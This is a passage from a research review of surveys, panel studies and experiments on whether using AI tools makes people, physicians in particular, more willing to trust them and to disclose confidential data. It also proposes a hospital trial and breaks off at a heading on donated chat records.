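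On the 100-point scale, respondents rated the sharing about four points less appropriate when they had not been told about the data collection than when they had been asked for consent in advance. Leaving in identifying details lowered the rating by two points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by a little over one. The recipient (a hospital or a large technology company) and the topic (work, health or personal relationships) made no detectable difference.

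That partly supports the theory, which predicts that the recipient and the type of information matter as well as the rules for passing it on. Respondents may have disliked all such sharing, since the average appropriateness rating was only 37.6. They may also have paid less attention to the details as they read 30 nearly identical paragraphs. The descriptions dealt with sharing after a conversation, so the ratings are weak evidence of what made people willing to type something in.

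### Access for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as comparing flights and booking one, and often needs access to a person's accounts to do it. With that access, disclosure no longer depends on what the person types. When the physician pastes a referral letter into a chatbot, she has at least seen what she is sharing, but an agent with access to her mailbox can read letters she has forgotten about and messages that arrive next month.

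Tran and colleagues found little willingness to give chatbots access in return for benefits. Respondents rated their willingness to do so in return for more personalised replies, and then for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. The averages below are on the same scale from 0 to 100.

| Type of access | For personalised replies | For a premium subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
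| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

A more recent survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), asked about tasks instead. In it, 289 US adults who had used AI before each judged nine tasks from a set of 45. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than professional tasks or those involving physical or mental health.

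The contrast over communication may come from the wording. "Access to my email" sounds like a loss of privacy, while help with a reply sounds like a service, although an agent may have to read the mailbox to write the reply. The surveys also used different samples, and agents improved a great deal between them. But the same person could refuse access and accept help without seeing a conflict, if she doesn't think about what the help requires.

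Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted more automation when they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the same task, or expected to save money. Privacy concerns had no link with the amount of automation they wanted once the analysis accounted for other factors. Privacy may still matter through its effect on trust, since someone who doubts that an agent will protect her data may trust it less. A model that already includes trust can then show little additional link between privacy concerns and the automation people want.

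Participants often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final decision. That protects them against an unwanted booking or a badly worded message, but it may do nothing to protect confidentiality, because the agent may have read the whole correspondence by the time a physician approves a reply.

*'The risks of AI spread faster'* (Moore, 2026) covers a report that found some workers giving AI tools their logins and even passwords to make their jobs easier. The report appears to come from Dashlane, which sells a password manager and so has a commercial interest in alarm about passwords. The headline finding fits the idea that convenience can outweigh caution, but it does not show how common the practice is or whether the workers had ever been more careful.

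### Two readings of one correlation

Across these surveys, people who use AI more tend to be more comfortable with it, but this pattern is hard to interpret. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) is a small survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of them in computer science. The 75 who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for the other 40. When the researchers accounted for how familiar students were with language models and how well they understood them, frequent users had about three times the odds of giving a higher trust rating (a coefficient of 1.14).

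Use may create trust. All 115 students might have started with an average trust score of 2.85, and the 75 who became regular users might have gained more than half a point because ChatGPT kept giving them good answers. Or trust may lead to use. The 75 might have averaged 3.43 from the first day and used ChatGPT often because they trusted it, while the other 40 found it less convincing and seldom used it. The survey would then have produced the same two averages without any student's trust having changed.

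Bouyzourn and Birch acknowledge both possibilities, and both can be true at once. A student who starts with slightly more trust in ChatGPT may use it more, have more good experiences and come to trust it even more. A small initial difference would then grow, and researchers who attributed the whole gap to experience would overstate its effect.

The researchers also interviewed four students, who described both gaining and losing trust. Tom, a computer science undergraduate, checked ChatGPT's answers, found them accurate or nearly so, and said, "I probably trust it more now than I did at the start". Ishaan, a postgraduate, began to trust it for gathering information but lost confidence when he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. What the two learned from using the tool depended on how well it performed and whether they checked. Neither talked about what happened to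 the text they entered.

Students who said they understood how language models work averaged 3.06 for trust, compared with 3.35 for those who did not or were unsure. The difference was only just statistically significant. Knowledge might make people cautious, or sceptical students might have been more interested in finding out how the technology works. Self-rated familiarity with language models had no significant link with trust, which counts against the idea that familiarity alone makes people trust a technology.

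Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it, but this result is ambiguous in the same way. Experience may have reassured them, or they may have tried AI for that task because they were already keen to delegate it. People who gave up after a bad experience would also count as having used AI, which could hide some of the reassurance that others gained.

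These explanations imply different outcomes if a hospital required all its physicians to use a chatbot under the same contract. If use creates trust, the reluctant physicians should come to trust the chatbot more over the following months, at least when it works well. If trust mainly determines who chooses to use it, the requirement would raise their use but leave their trust about the same. To test which explanation is right, the hospital would need a panel study that began before the physicians first used the chatbot, with separate questions about trust in its competence and trust in its confidentiality.

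## What surveys repeated over time show

Some repeated surveys question a new sample each time, which shows how a profession or population is changing. Panel studies return to the same people, which shows whether individuals change. If professionals grow more comfortable with AI tools as they use them, both designs should show an increase. Surveys with new samples do show rising use and more admitted sharing, but a panel study of Americans reportedly found that people became less willing to disclose information to AI.

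In surveys by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit that promotes online safety, the share of people who admitted to sharing sensitive work information with AI tools rose from 38% to 43%. The share could rise this much even if nobody became less careful. Suppose 70% of AI users who work with client or financial records share something sensitive, while 20% of other users do. If people who work with such records grew from 36% to 46% of all AI users, perhaps because banks and law firms had begun to buy AI tools, the overall share would rise from 38% to 43%. People may also be more willing to admit to sharing once AI use has become ordinary at work.

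### American physicians from 2023 to 2026

The headline finding of the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is that more than 80% of US physicians now use AI in their work, double the share in 2023. The exact figure, 81%, combines 72% who named at least one use with 9% who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. Physicians who don't know what is available may not use any of it, so 72% is the better estimate. The comparable figures were 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024, so the increase is still large.

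The association also changed its questions. In 2024 it added an option for physicians who were uncertain, and 18% chose it. The share reporting no use fell from 62% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, but most of that fall came from the new option, since the share naming a use rose by only 10 points. For 2026 the association lengthened the list of uses from 15 to 17 and began to count some incomplete questionnaires. It warns that physicians may also have become better at recognising AI in software they already had.

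A physician counted as a user if she ticked any item on the list, even if she rarely did what it described. The individual items are more informative about disclosure because only some require patient data.

| Use of AI in the practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
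| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The largest increase was in research summaries, which a physician can get without mentioning a patient. But the share using AI to summarise charts, which requires access to patient records, more than doubled. More physicians are therefore giving AI tools patient data, or working in places that do. The question about use did not cover who supplied the tool, so the increase could come mostly from software that hospitals have under contract.

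Physicians' opinions of AI improved more slowly than their use of it grew. The share who thought it gave them an advantage in caring for patients rose from 65% in 2023 to 76% in 2026, and the share who felt more excited than concerned went from 30% to 37%. Of ten aspects of medical practice in the 2026 survey, patient privacy was the only one that more physicians expected AI to harm than to help.

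Their concern also depended on who provided the tool. About 71% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools that the institution provided or sponsored. The association first asked this in 2026, so its surveys cannot yet show whether the concern is growing or fading. The gap suggests that an employer's approval reassures many physicians. A profession could therefore become more comfortable on average simply because more hospitals had bought an approved tool.

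### Acceptance in Switzerland and trust on Reddit

The general public has not always become more optimistic about AI, although the physicians' growing optimism might reflect a general change in attitudes. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two representative surveys of the Swiss population, one of 1,514 people in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and one of 1,488 people in the summer of 2023. Acceptance of AI fell significantly in four of seven scenarios in which AI might help make a decision, and people wanted more human oversight.

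This counts against the idea that people accept a technology once it becomes familiar, because AI was far more familiar in 2023 than in 2022. But the study compared only the two samples as wholes, so acceptance might have risen among people who had used a chatbot and fallen among those who had only read about one. The scenarios also concerned decisions made with AI, and someone who objects to an algorithm making decisions about her may still paste a contract into ChatGPT.

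Reddit provides a longer record. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 posts from 39 of the site's forums. People labelled a representative sample for trust and distrust, and the team used classification models to label the rest.

Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* found that about 31% of forum posts from November 2022 to June 2025 expressed trust and 26% expressed distrust. Most of the others expressed neither. Trust rose modestly around several major releases in 2023, and distrust rose around an OpenAI developer event late that year, but trust kept a small lead throughout. At least in these forums, there was no clear shift towards or away from trust over the two and a half years, even as the public gained experience with chatbots.

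Personal experience was the most common reason people gave for both trusting and distrusting AI. They mostly wrote about whether the tools were accurate and reliable. This fits the view that people learn how competent the tools are by using them, and sometimes think less of them as a result, but it leaves trust in confidentiality largely unmeasured. The people posting also changed over time. Enthusiasts might have written most of the posts in 2022 and disappointed newcomers most of those in 2025, and an overall balance between trust and distrust could hide large changes of mind in both directions.

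### Six surveys of the same Americans

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* avoids this problem because it follows individuals. The German institute surveyed the same group of Americans six times, every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, a draft description of the study, explains that the team chose the United States because Apple was about to build AI into its devices there, and they expected this to bring many people into contact with AI during the study.

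An abstract from the podcast network WRKdefined describes what appears to be the main result. Over ten months, participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. Willingness to delegate fell most for personal writing and held fairly steady for professional writing. The abstract does not name the Tübingen institute, but the six waves, the ten months and the sample of more than 1,000 Americans all match. It gives no figures for the declines.

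The institute measured these attitudes with several questionnaires, repeated in every wave. The table shows the main ones, as listed in the institute's *Database API Reference*. Consistency is measured by Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is higher when people give similar answers to the different statements in a questionnaire. Its usual maximum is 1.

| Measure | Range of scores | Consistency across the six waves |
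|---|---|---|
| Attitude to disclosing data to AI | 1 to 7 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Preferred amount of AI help with writing | 1 to 4 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Comfort with delegating various types of task | 1 to 5 | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| Trust in the competence of one's favourite AI | 1 to 5 | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| Trust in its dependability | 1 to 5 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

The disclosure questionnaire is highly consistent, so random answers are unlikely to explain a fall in its average. But it measures an attitude toward disclosure, and actual disclosure increased over time in the chats that users of AI tools donated to researchers.

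The writing questionnaire covered eight tasks, including a work email, a job application, a summary of a business meeting, a condolence card, a personal letter and a birthday invitation. None of these descriptions specifies what the text would contain. A participant who wanted the same amount of help with meeting summaries in July as in September may have started or stopped removing clients' names. The steady result for professional writing is therefore weak evidence about sensitive material. It does count against the idea that people hand over more of their work as the months pass, at least over a period this short.

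The questionnaires also defined AI broadly enough to include Siri and Amazon's Alexa as well as ChatGPT and Claude. Some answers may be about voice assistants at home, which raise different worries from chatbots at work.

### Who remained at the end

Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports that the first wave had 1,007 participants and the sixth had 434, or 43% of the original number. The institute tried to keep people by raising the pay with each wave and offering a $10 bonus for completing all six. According to its *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, only people who had taken part in all five earlier waves were invited to the last one.

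Henestrosa's draft mentions excluding people who neither used AI nor intended to. If the team did this after the first wave, part of the drop in participants was deliberate. Active users dropped out less than the overall numbers suggest. Klein and Utz's *Tool or Social Actor?* reports 617 of them in the first wave and 485 in the fourth, a loss of about a fifth in six months.

Drop-out could explain the decline if the people who left had been more willing to disclose than those who stayed, but there is some reason to think they were less willing. Removing people with no interest in AI should have raised the average, and sceptics may have tired of answering questions about chatbots. If so, the true decline would be larger than the averages indicate.

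The simplest check is to compare the first and last answers of the 434 people who completed the study. The institute has stored the cleaned answers from all six waves in an online repository, so other researchers could do this and publish the size of the change. The result would describe only people willing to fill in six long questionnaires about AI. According to Henestrosa's draft, the sample does not represent Americans in general, and tiredness may have affected answers to the longest questionnaires, in waves one and six, which are the two needed for this comparison.

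### Change within a person

Luther and Kimmerle's *Handing over the Pen?* used only the panel's first wave, so it compares different people rather than following the same people over time. Participants who considered AI more trustworthy or more humanlike wanted more help from it with writing, but those who considered it more intelligent did not. Like any one-time survey, this cannot show whether trust came before the wish to delegate.

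Ehrhardt's analysis is designed to answer that question. It compares each participant with herself by subtracting her own average from each of her ratings:

deviation in one wave = rating in that wave − the person's average over all waves

Suppose two invented participants, Anna and Ben, rate their trust in their favourite AIs several times. Anna's ratings average 4.0 and Ben's average 2.5. In March, Anna rates her trust at 3.5 and Ben rates his at 3.0. Anna still trusts her AI more than Ben trusts his, but she is half a point below her usual level and he is half a point above his. If changes in trust lead to changes in delegation, Ben should be more willing than usual to delegate in May, and Anna less. Anna's trusting character doesn't affect the comparison, because it raises all her ratings equally.

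Ehrhardt uses this method to test whether people trust an AI more after finding it more useful or less creepy, whether increased trust makes them more willing to delegate two months later, and whether that willingness leads them to use AI for more tasks by the end of the study. The analysis also tests whether losses of trust have stronger effects than gains, as the research on disappointed expectations would predict. Ehrhardt registered the tests in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a favorable result. The abstract of the talk describes the tests but does not give their results.

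The WRKdefined abstract reports that trust consistently predicted willingness to delegate and disclose. Even if that finding holds, it doesn't show whether trust and willingness rose or fell over the ten months. It also doesn't show that one caused the other. News of a data leak, for example, could lower people's trust in March and their willingness to disclose in May, without the first change causing the second.

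### Why willingness might have fallen

People may have learned the limits of AI by using it. WRKdefined's abstract favours this explanation and calls the process calibration. The explanation fits the difference between personal and professional writing well. A meeting summary only has to be correct, but someone who lets a chatbot write a condolence card may find the result hollow or regret not having written it herself.

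However, the panel data cannot show whether people's trust became better calibrated, because the questionnaires measured only their opinions of AI tools. The institute also tested participants' knowledge of AI with 18 factual questions in each wave. If people were learning, those whose scores rose most might also have changed their attitudes most. But the test's consistency was only 0.27 to 0.35, so it may be too crude to show this.

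Learning is a weaker explanation for the fall in willingness to disclose, because people see little of what happens to their data. The two declines could still be connected. A participant who no longer wants help with personal letters has less reason to tell a chatbot about her family, so she might report less willingness to disclose even if she has learned nothing about the provider.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' confidence in AI's reliability rose over three survey waves, while their average rating of data safety fell from 5.5 in the second wave to 4.9 in the third. The paper interprets the fall as growing caution. But only 36 people took part in the second wave and 23 in the third, and if the two groups were independent, a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in five. The share who considered using AI for an academic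 thesis to be cheating went from 67% to 39% and then to 70%, which also shows how unstable results from such small samples are.

Alternatively, the public mood may have changed. The Swiss surveys, which ended a year before the Tübingen panel began, show that acceptance can fall across a population within 18 months, whatever individuals have experienced. If that happened here, participants who seldom used AI should have become wary about as quickly as daily users. The steady result for professional writing counts somewhat against this explanation, because a general turn against AI should have affected work emails too. However, people may keep using a tool at work that they have come to dislike.

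Early enthusiasm may also have worn off. People try a new tool on many tasks, including personal ones such as writing birthday invitations, and then keep it for those where it saves time. This would explain why use for personal writing fell most. If so, use should fall steeply in the first few months, mainly among new users, and then level off. But most participants already used AI when the panel began, almost two years after ChatGPT appeared, so the novelty should have passed for many of them before the first questionnaire.

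The surveys themselves may also be a cause. Someone asked every two months about disclosing data to AI may start to worry about something she had previously ignored. To test this, the institute could have asked a new group the same questions in July 2025. If the newcomers had been as willing to disclose as the original participants were in September 2024, repeated questioning would be the likelier explanation.

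Of these explanations, learning best fits the results on delegation, because it accounts for the difference between personal and professional tasks without assuming that most participants were new to AI. The evidence on disclosure does not favour any of the explanations. Most participants were also past the stage of refusing AI altogether, and they answered as private individuals. A physician who at first refuses to enter anything about a patient could still become more comfortable during her first year, even as people who have used chatbots for two years become more selective.

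## What experiments show about trust and disclosure

Surveys record people's existing habits, but experimenters can decide who talks to a chatbot, how often and about what. If they assign people to groups at random, the groups should start out alike, so any later difference probably comes from the assignment. Such experiments could show whether using a chatbot builds trust or whether people who already trust chatbots use them more. In most of the experiments below, however, every participant used a chatbot, and the researchers varied something else, such as its memory or the topic.

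### Talking to a chatbot day after day

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 online participants talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One kept nothing between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire.

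After each session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the conversation had been "intimate or deep". The ratings rose by about 0.11 points per session, and memory made no detectable difference. This change from one day to the next was small (d = 0.12, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation), but the ratings rose by about 0.44 points from the first day to the fifth.

The researchers also used Google's Gemini to count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in participants' messages. From the first session to the last, the count rose by about 0.6 in the group without memory and by about 1.0 in the group with it. Memory may have led people to reveal more without noticing. The evidence is tentative because the researchers made many exploratory comparisons without correcting for their number, and the difference between the two groups' overall averages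 (3.34 and 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance.

A higher count doesn't necessarily mean more sensitive disclosure, since a preference for red wine counts as much as a painful memory. Personal facts such as age or occupation, which can help identify someone, were the rarest of the four kinds of disclosure. The memory group's extra disclosures were mainly opinions and experiences.

We also can't be very confident that repeated use caused the rise over the five days. The first topic on the researchers' list was the ideal relationship, and the third was boundaries with a particular person. If everyone followed that order, the later conversations may have felt deeper because of their topics.

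Participants' agreement that people may share intimate information with AI also rose by 0.74 points over the study, compared with 0.17 for seeking advice from AI. But everyone had spent the week talking to a chatbot, so the study cannot show how much opinions would have changed without those conversations. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

A smaller study found a similar rise in comfort. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) followed 24 university students through ten daily conversations of about five minutes with a voice agent that could recall earlier sessions. The students rated their comfort in discussing a wide range of topics and personal matters with the agent. Their ratings rose by 0.081 points per session on a seven-point scale, or about 0.7 points from the first session to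 the last.

The students' sense of familiarity with the agent did not change as they kept using it. The researchers measured familiarity as a feeling of acquaintance and empathy, so the students may still have learned a lot about how the agent worked. Students who felt in one session that the agent remembered and understood them were more comfortable disclosing information to it in the next. A memory rating one point higher was associated with a comfort rating about 0.17 points higher.

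Social penetration theory predicts this kind of gradual opening up, but the study had no comparison group. The students also had to speak English, so some of the added comfort may have come from practice in the language. One student began to treat the sessions as speaking practice after the agent failed to recall the name of the student's cat.

Neither study can establish whether people disclosed information because they were developing a relationship or because the benefits in their privacy calculus were growing. In the DeepMind study, participants came to feel closer to the chatbot over the five days, but they also came to find it more competent and useful.

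### A month of harmless or personal topics

A longer experiment tested whether the topic matters. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), working with OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Before and after the month, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both AI and a human.

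| Assigned topics | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Using AI daily for a month on harmless topics did not make people more willing to bring personal issues to it. This counts against the simplest version of the common account, that familiarity alone makes people comfortable. If professionals respond the same way, asking textbook questions for a year would not make the physician more willing to paste in a patient's file, but using AI for her first anonymised referral letter might.

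People may not need much practice with personal topics, though. A language model classified 43.1% of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, but only 9.6% in the free-choice group. The preference for AI still rose nearly as much in the free-choice group.

The table also shows that 31.6% of the personal group already chose AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. This is a problem because randomly assigned groups should start out similar. If the groups were about the same size, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Uneven drop-out could explain it, since the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preferences and still found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. The adjustment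 helps, but it cannot correct for other differences between the people who stayed in each group.

In two shorter experiments, the same researchers randomly assigned people to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared whether people had originally wanted the AI or the human. Disappointment with the human listeners may explain some of the gap, because participants who had asked for a human received less emotional support from one than they had expected.

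These experiments are unusual in measuring beliefs about confidentiality separately. Before the chats, participants rated sharing with an AI as slightly more confidential than sharing with a stranger, by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. But of the four beliefs measured, confidentiality was the most weakly linked to the choice of chat partner, with an odds ratio of 1.36, compared with 3.25 for emotional support and 2.25 for freedom from judgement.

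The researchers had described the conversation as anonymous and confidential, which removed much of the reason to worry about confidentiality. The result is therefore weak evidence that confidentiality matters little to people who want to talk. A physician deciding whether to upload a patient's file has no such assurance from an experimenter.

### How trust moves during one piece of work

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examined a task closer to office work than emotional conversation is. It had 302 people write an argumentative essay with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and rate their trust in the model from 1 to 7 at the start and again after each exchange.

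Trust was stable for 76.5% of participants, rose by at least two points for 15.6%, and fell by that much for only 1%. For the rest, it changed by two points or more and then returned close to its starting level. The participants whose trust rose, about one in six, had started out warier, with an average of 4.0 compared with almost 6.0 for those whose trust was stable.

The method probably undercounts gains, because someone who began at 6 or 7 had no room to rise by two points. It may also exaggerate how strongly gains depended on low starting trust, because some people give an unusually low first rating by chance and will tend to give higher ratings later even if their trust hasn't changed. All participants had used a language model within the previous month, so any early wariness may already have passed.

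Park and colleagues asked how much participants trusted the model to support them in the writing task, which is mostly trust in competence. The essays contained nothing confidential, but another result suggests that disclosure could grow without trust in confidentiality. More than a quarter of participants lost at least two points of confidence in their ability to do the task alone, and a larger share of their requests were for direct edits than among participants whose self-confidence was stable.

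A chatbot can explain how to structure a referral letter without seeing one, but it needs the letter itself to edit it. A physician who begins to doubt her own writing may therefore paste in whole drafts where she once asked for general advice, even if her opinion of the chatbot's provider hasn't changed. However, the study doesn't show whether participants lost confidence because the model edited their work or asked for edits because they had already lost confidence.

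### Carry-over from harmless to sensitive tasks

When a physician first considers using a chatbot for a patient's file, most of what she knows about it comes from easier tasks with no patient details. If her good opinion from those tasks carries over, she may trust it with the file before she has any evidence of how well it handles one. A cautious start would then be less protective than it seems, because the harmless tasks would build the trust that leads her to sensitive ones.

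*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to another. The researchers gave 240 people three unrelated tasks in random order (finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures). Participants believed they were working with one AI system, but the researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten questions, and participants could answer each one themselves or leave it to the AI. After each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

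People carried some of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those whose estimate was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Suppose one physician finishes a month of spelling corrections believing that the tool is right 90% of the time, while a colleague believes it is right 50% of the time. If the same pattern holds, when both start using it for discharge reports, the first physician's estimate of its accuracy will be about 12 points higher than the colleague's. In the experiment, a 12-point higher estimate was associated with just over 20% higher odds of leaving a question to the AI.

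The order of tasks was random, and the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted what people expected on the next. This suggests that the carry-over was not just optimists giving high estimates throughout. The effect of accuracy disappeared when the analysis included people's beliefs at the end of the earlier task, as it should if accuracy works by changing those beliefs.

Inherited expectations could also take a long time to correct. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. They saw the correct answer every time, whereas the physician gets no such feedback about confidentiality. If her good opinion of the tool's accuracy did raise her trust in its confidentiality, any resulting mistake could last much longer.

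It is unknown whether accurate answers make people more willing to confide in an AI tool. Biswas and colleagues tested only whether beliefs about accuracy carry over, while the OpenAI experiment measured whom people preferred to talk to. Both results would fit if accurate answers led people to expect accuracy elsewhere without making them any more willing to confide. If so, the physician's caution about patient files could survive months of good results, at least until the tool becomes useful enough for her to accept the risk.

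### When an agent does the sharing

An AI agent can pass on information that its user never typed into the message. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes what people find acceptable. They showed 169 people in the United States scenarios in which someone shares private information with another person, such as news about a friend who has survived violence from a partner. They randomly assigned participants to scenarios in which the sender either wrote to the other person directly or had an AI assistant that sent the message automatically.

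For each scenario, participants accepted or rejected nine versions of the message, which varied in detail and in how clearly they identified the person. In one scenario, the vaguest version said only that a friend was settling into a healthier routine. The most explicit gave her name, the place where she jogged and the support group she attended.

The use of an AI assistant had no significant effect on acceptance overall, but it made people less tolerant of identifying details. The effect was clearest among participants who imagined receiving the message. When the message was about somebody other than the sender, their acceptance fell by 13 to 15 percentage points for versions with a name or another direct identifier, and rose by 14 to 16 points for the more detailed but anonymous versions. These opposite shifts help explain why the overall effect was so small.

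A physician who lets an agent write to a colleague about a patient is sending someone else's information. Guo and colleagues reported no reliable change in the acceptance of any single version among participants in that role. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect physicians to become more careful with patients' details just because an agent sends the message.

The wording also makes the cause uncertain. Participants in the AI group judged messages that an assistant "automatically shared", which implies that nobody checked them first. They may have objected more to the lack of a check than to the AI. A third group, in which the assistant drafts the message and the user approves it, would separate these two explanations.

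The scenarios also leave out the step that matters most for confidentiality, which is sharing private information with the assistant. The assistant already has the information, and participants judge only what it may tell other people.

### Tools that flag sensitive text

Software can also warn users before they send a prompt. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) describe several such tools. Casper automatically replaces identifying details with placeholders. CLEAR summarises the relevant privacy policy and explains what could go wrong. In a test of Rescriber, users tended to replace a detail with a more general description when the chatbot needed the context, and to delete it when it didn't.

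Nezhad and colleagues built a panel into a copy of ChatGPT's interface. When a user tried to send a message, software running in the browser looked for names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and birth dates. The panel listed what the software found and offered to replace each item with a label, a false value or something less specific, such as only the year of a birth date. It also included shortcuts to the memory and training settings. Users could ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

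Ten computer science students completed two one-hour sessions of ordinary tasks, such as writing emails and summarising documents, with material that contained personal details. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about privacy. Without a panel for protecting sensitive details, the students concentrated on their tasks and paid little attention to confidentiality. With the panel, they noticed and protected more sensitive details, both through the panel and by hand. Showing students that they could refuse to let their data be used for training also led them to notice and use that option. This suggests that some disclosure comes from inattention, since a reminder reduced it without telling students anything new about the provider.

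The evidence is limited because the session with the panel always came second. The order of the two task sets varied between students, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the change. But all the students had already spent an hour with similar material, which may have made some of them more careful. A stronger test would give half the students the panel in their first session. It would also run for weeks, because people may learn to dismiss a warning that appears every time they press send.

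Nezhad and colleagues deliberately designed the panel not to flag health and financial details, so that they could see whether students went beyond its suggestions. This gap could be dangerous for professionals. A physician who replaces a name and a birth date with one click may feel that she has dealt with privacy and leave in a rare diagnosis that identifies the patient. Brandimarte and colleagues found that a feeling of control can increase disclosure, and a reassuring panel might have the same effect. Researchers could test this by counting the unflagged details that users remove with and without the panel. If the panel gives false reassurance, users who have it will remove fewer.

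### The missing trial with professionals

The participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. They talked about their own lives, worked on set tasks or judged imaginary messages, and no client, patient or professional licence was at risk. Researchers paid many of the participants to hold conversations that a cautious person might have avoided.

It is hard to predict how the results would differ for professionals. A lawyer who could lose her licence has more reason to hold back than a study participant paid to discuss friendship for 20 minutes. But the secrets she handles belong to other people, and a deadline may put more pressure on her than anything in an experiment.

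A trial in hospitals could provide better evidence. Researchers could recruit a group of hospitals that are about to introduce a chatbot under an enterprise contract that permits patient data, and randomly assign whole wards to one of three arrangements for the first three months. Some wards would use the chatbot only for tasks without patient details, such as textbook questions, some would use it for everything, and the rest would wait. Assigning wards instead of individuals would make colleagues less likely to pass habits between groups.

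All the physicians would learn about the contract at the start. They would rate their trust in the tool's competence and in its confidentiality separately, before anyone had access and every month afterwards. The main explanations differ in how they predict trust in confidentiality would change.

| If trust in confidentiality depends mainly on... | Harmless tasks only | All tasks | Still waiting |
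|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of the tool | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Practice with patient details | No change | Rises | No change |
| The hospital's approval | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The trial would also have to measure behaviour. At the start and after three months, each physician could use the chatbot in a supervised session to write a discharge letter for a fictional patient. The file would contain details that the letter doesn't need, such as the patient's employer and an old psychiatric admission. Researchers would count how many of these details each physician enters. If the count rises while the physician's trust in confidentiality stays the same, usefulness or habit would explain the rise better than growing trust would.

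Physicians might reasonably disclose more to the approved tool because the contract covers it. A second test could therefore have them do a similar task in a mock chatbot that displays consumer terms. If physicians who have practised with the approved tool also disclose more to the mock chatbot than those still waiting, their comfort has spread to a tool the contract doesn't cover.

Such a trial would need to be fairly large. The usual formula for comparing two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is:

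people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Akbulut and colleagues designed their study to detect effects as small as d = 0.3, which requires about 175 physicians in each group. Physicians on the same ward tend to resemble one another, so each additional physician from a ward adds less information. With ten physicians per ward and 5% of the variation lying between wards, the number needed rises by 45%, to about 254 per group. This means 26 wards per group, or 78 in all. Detecting an effect as small as 0.12 would require more than six times as many.

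Researchers would also have to keep surveying physicians who stop using the chatbot. After three months, every ward could get full access while the surveys continue for the rest of the year. The data would then include the early refusers from the beginning, and their answers would show whether they had changed their minds or had only started using the chatbot because everyone around them did.

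## What records of actual use show

Chat records show what people typed without relying on them to remember or admit it. The available records come from ChatGPT users who donated their chats, physicians who used a free AI website, and employees whose companies monitor what they send to AI tools. All three sets contain personal or confidential material, and the share of people disclosing it in the donated chats rose over time. None of the records includes a measure of trust, so growing comfort is only one possible explanation for the increase.

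### Chats donated by 300 people

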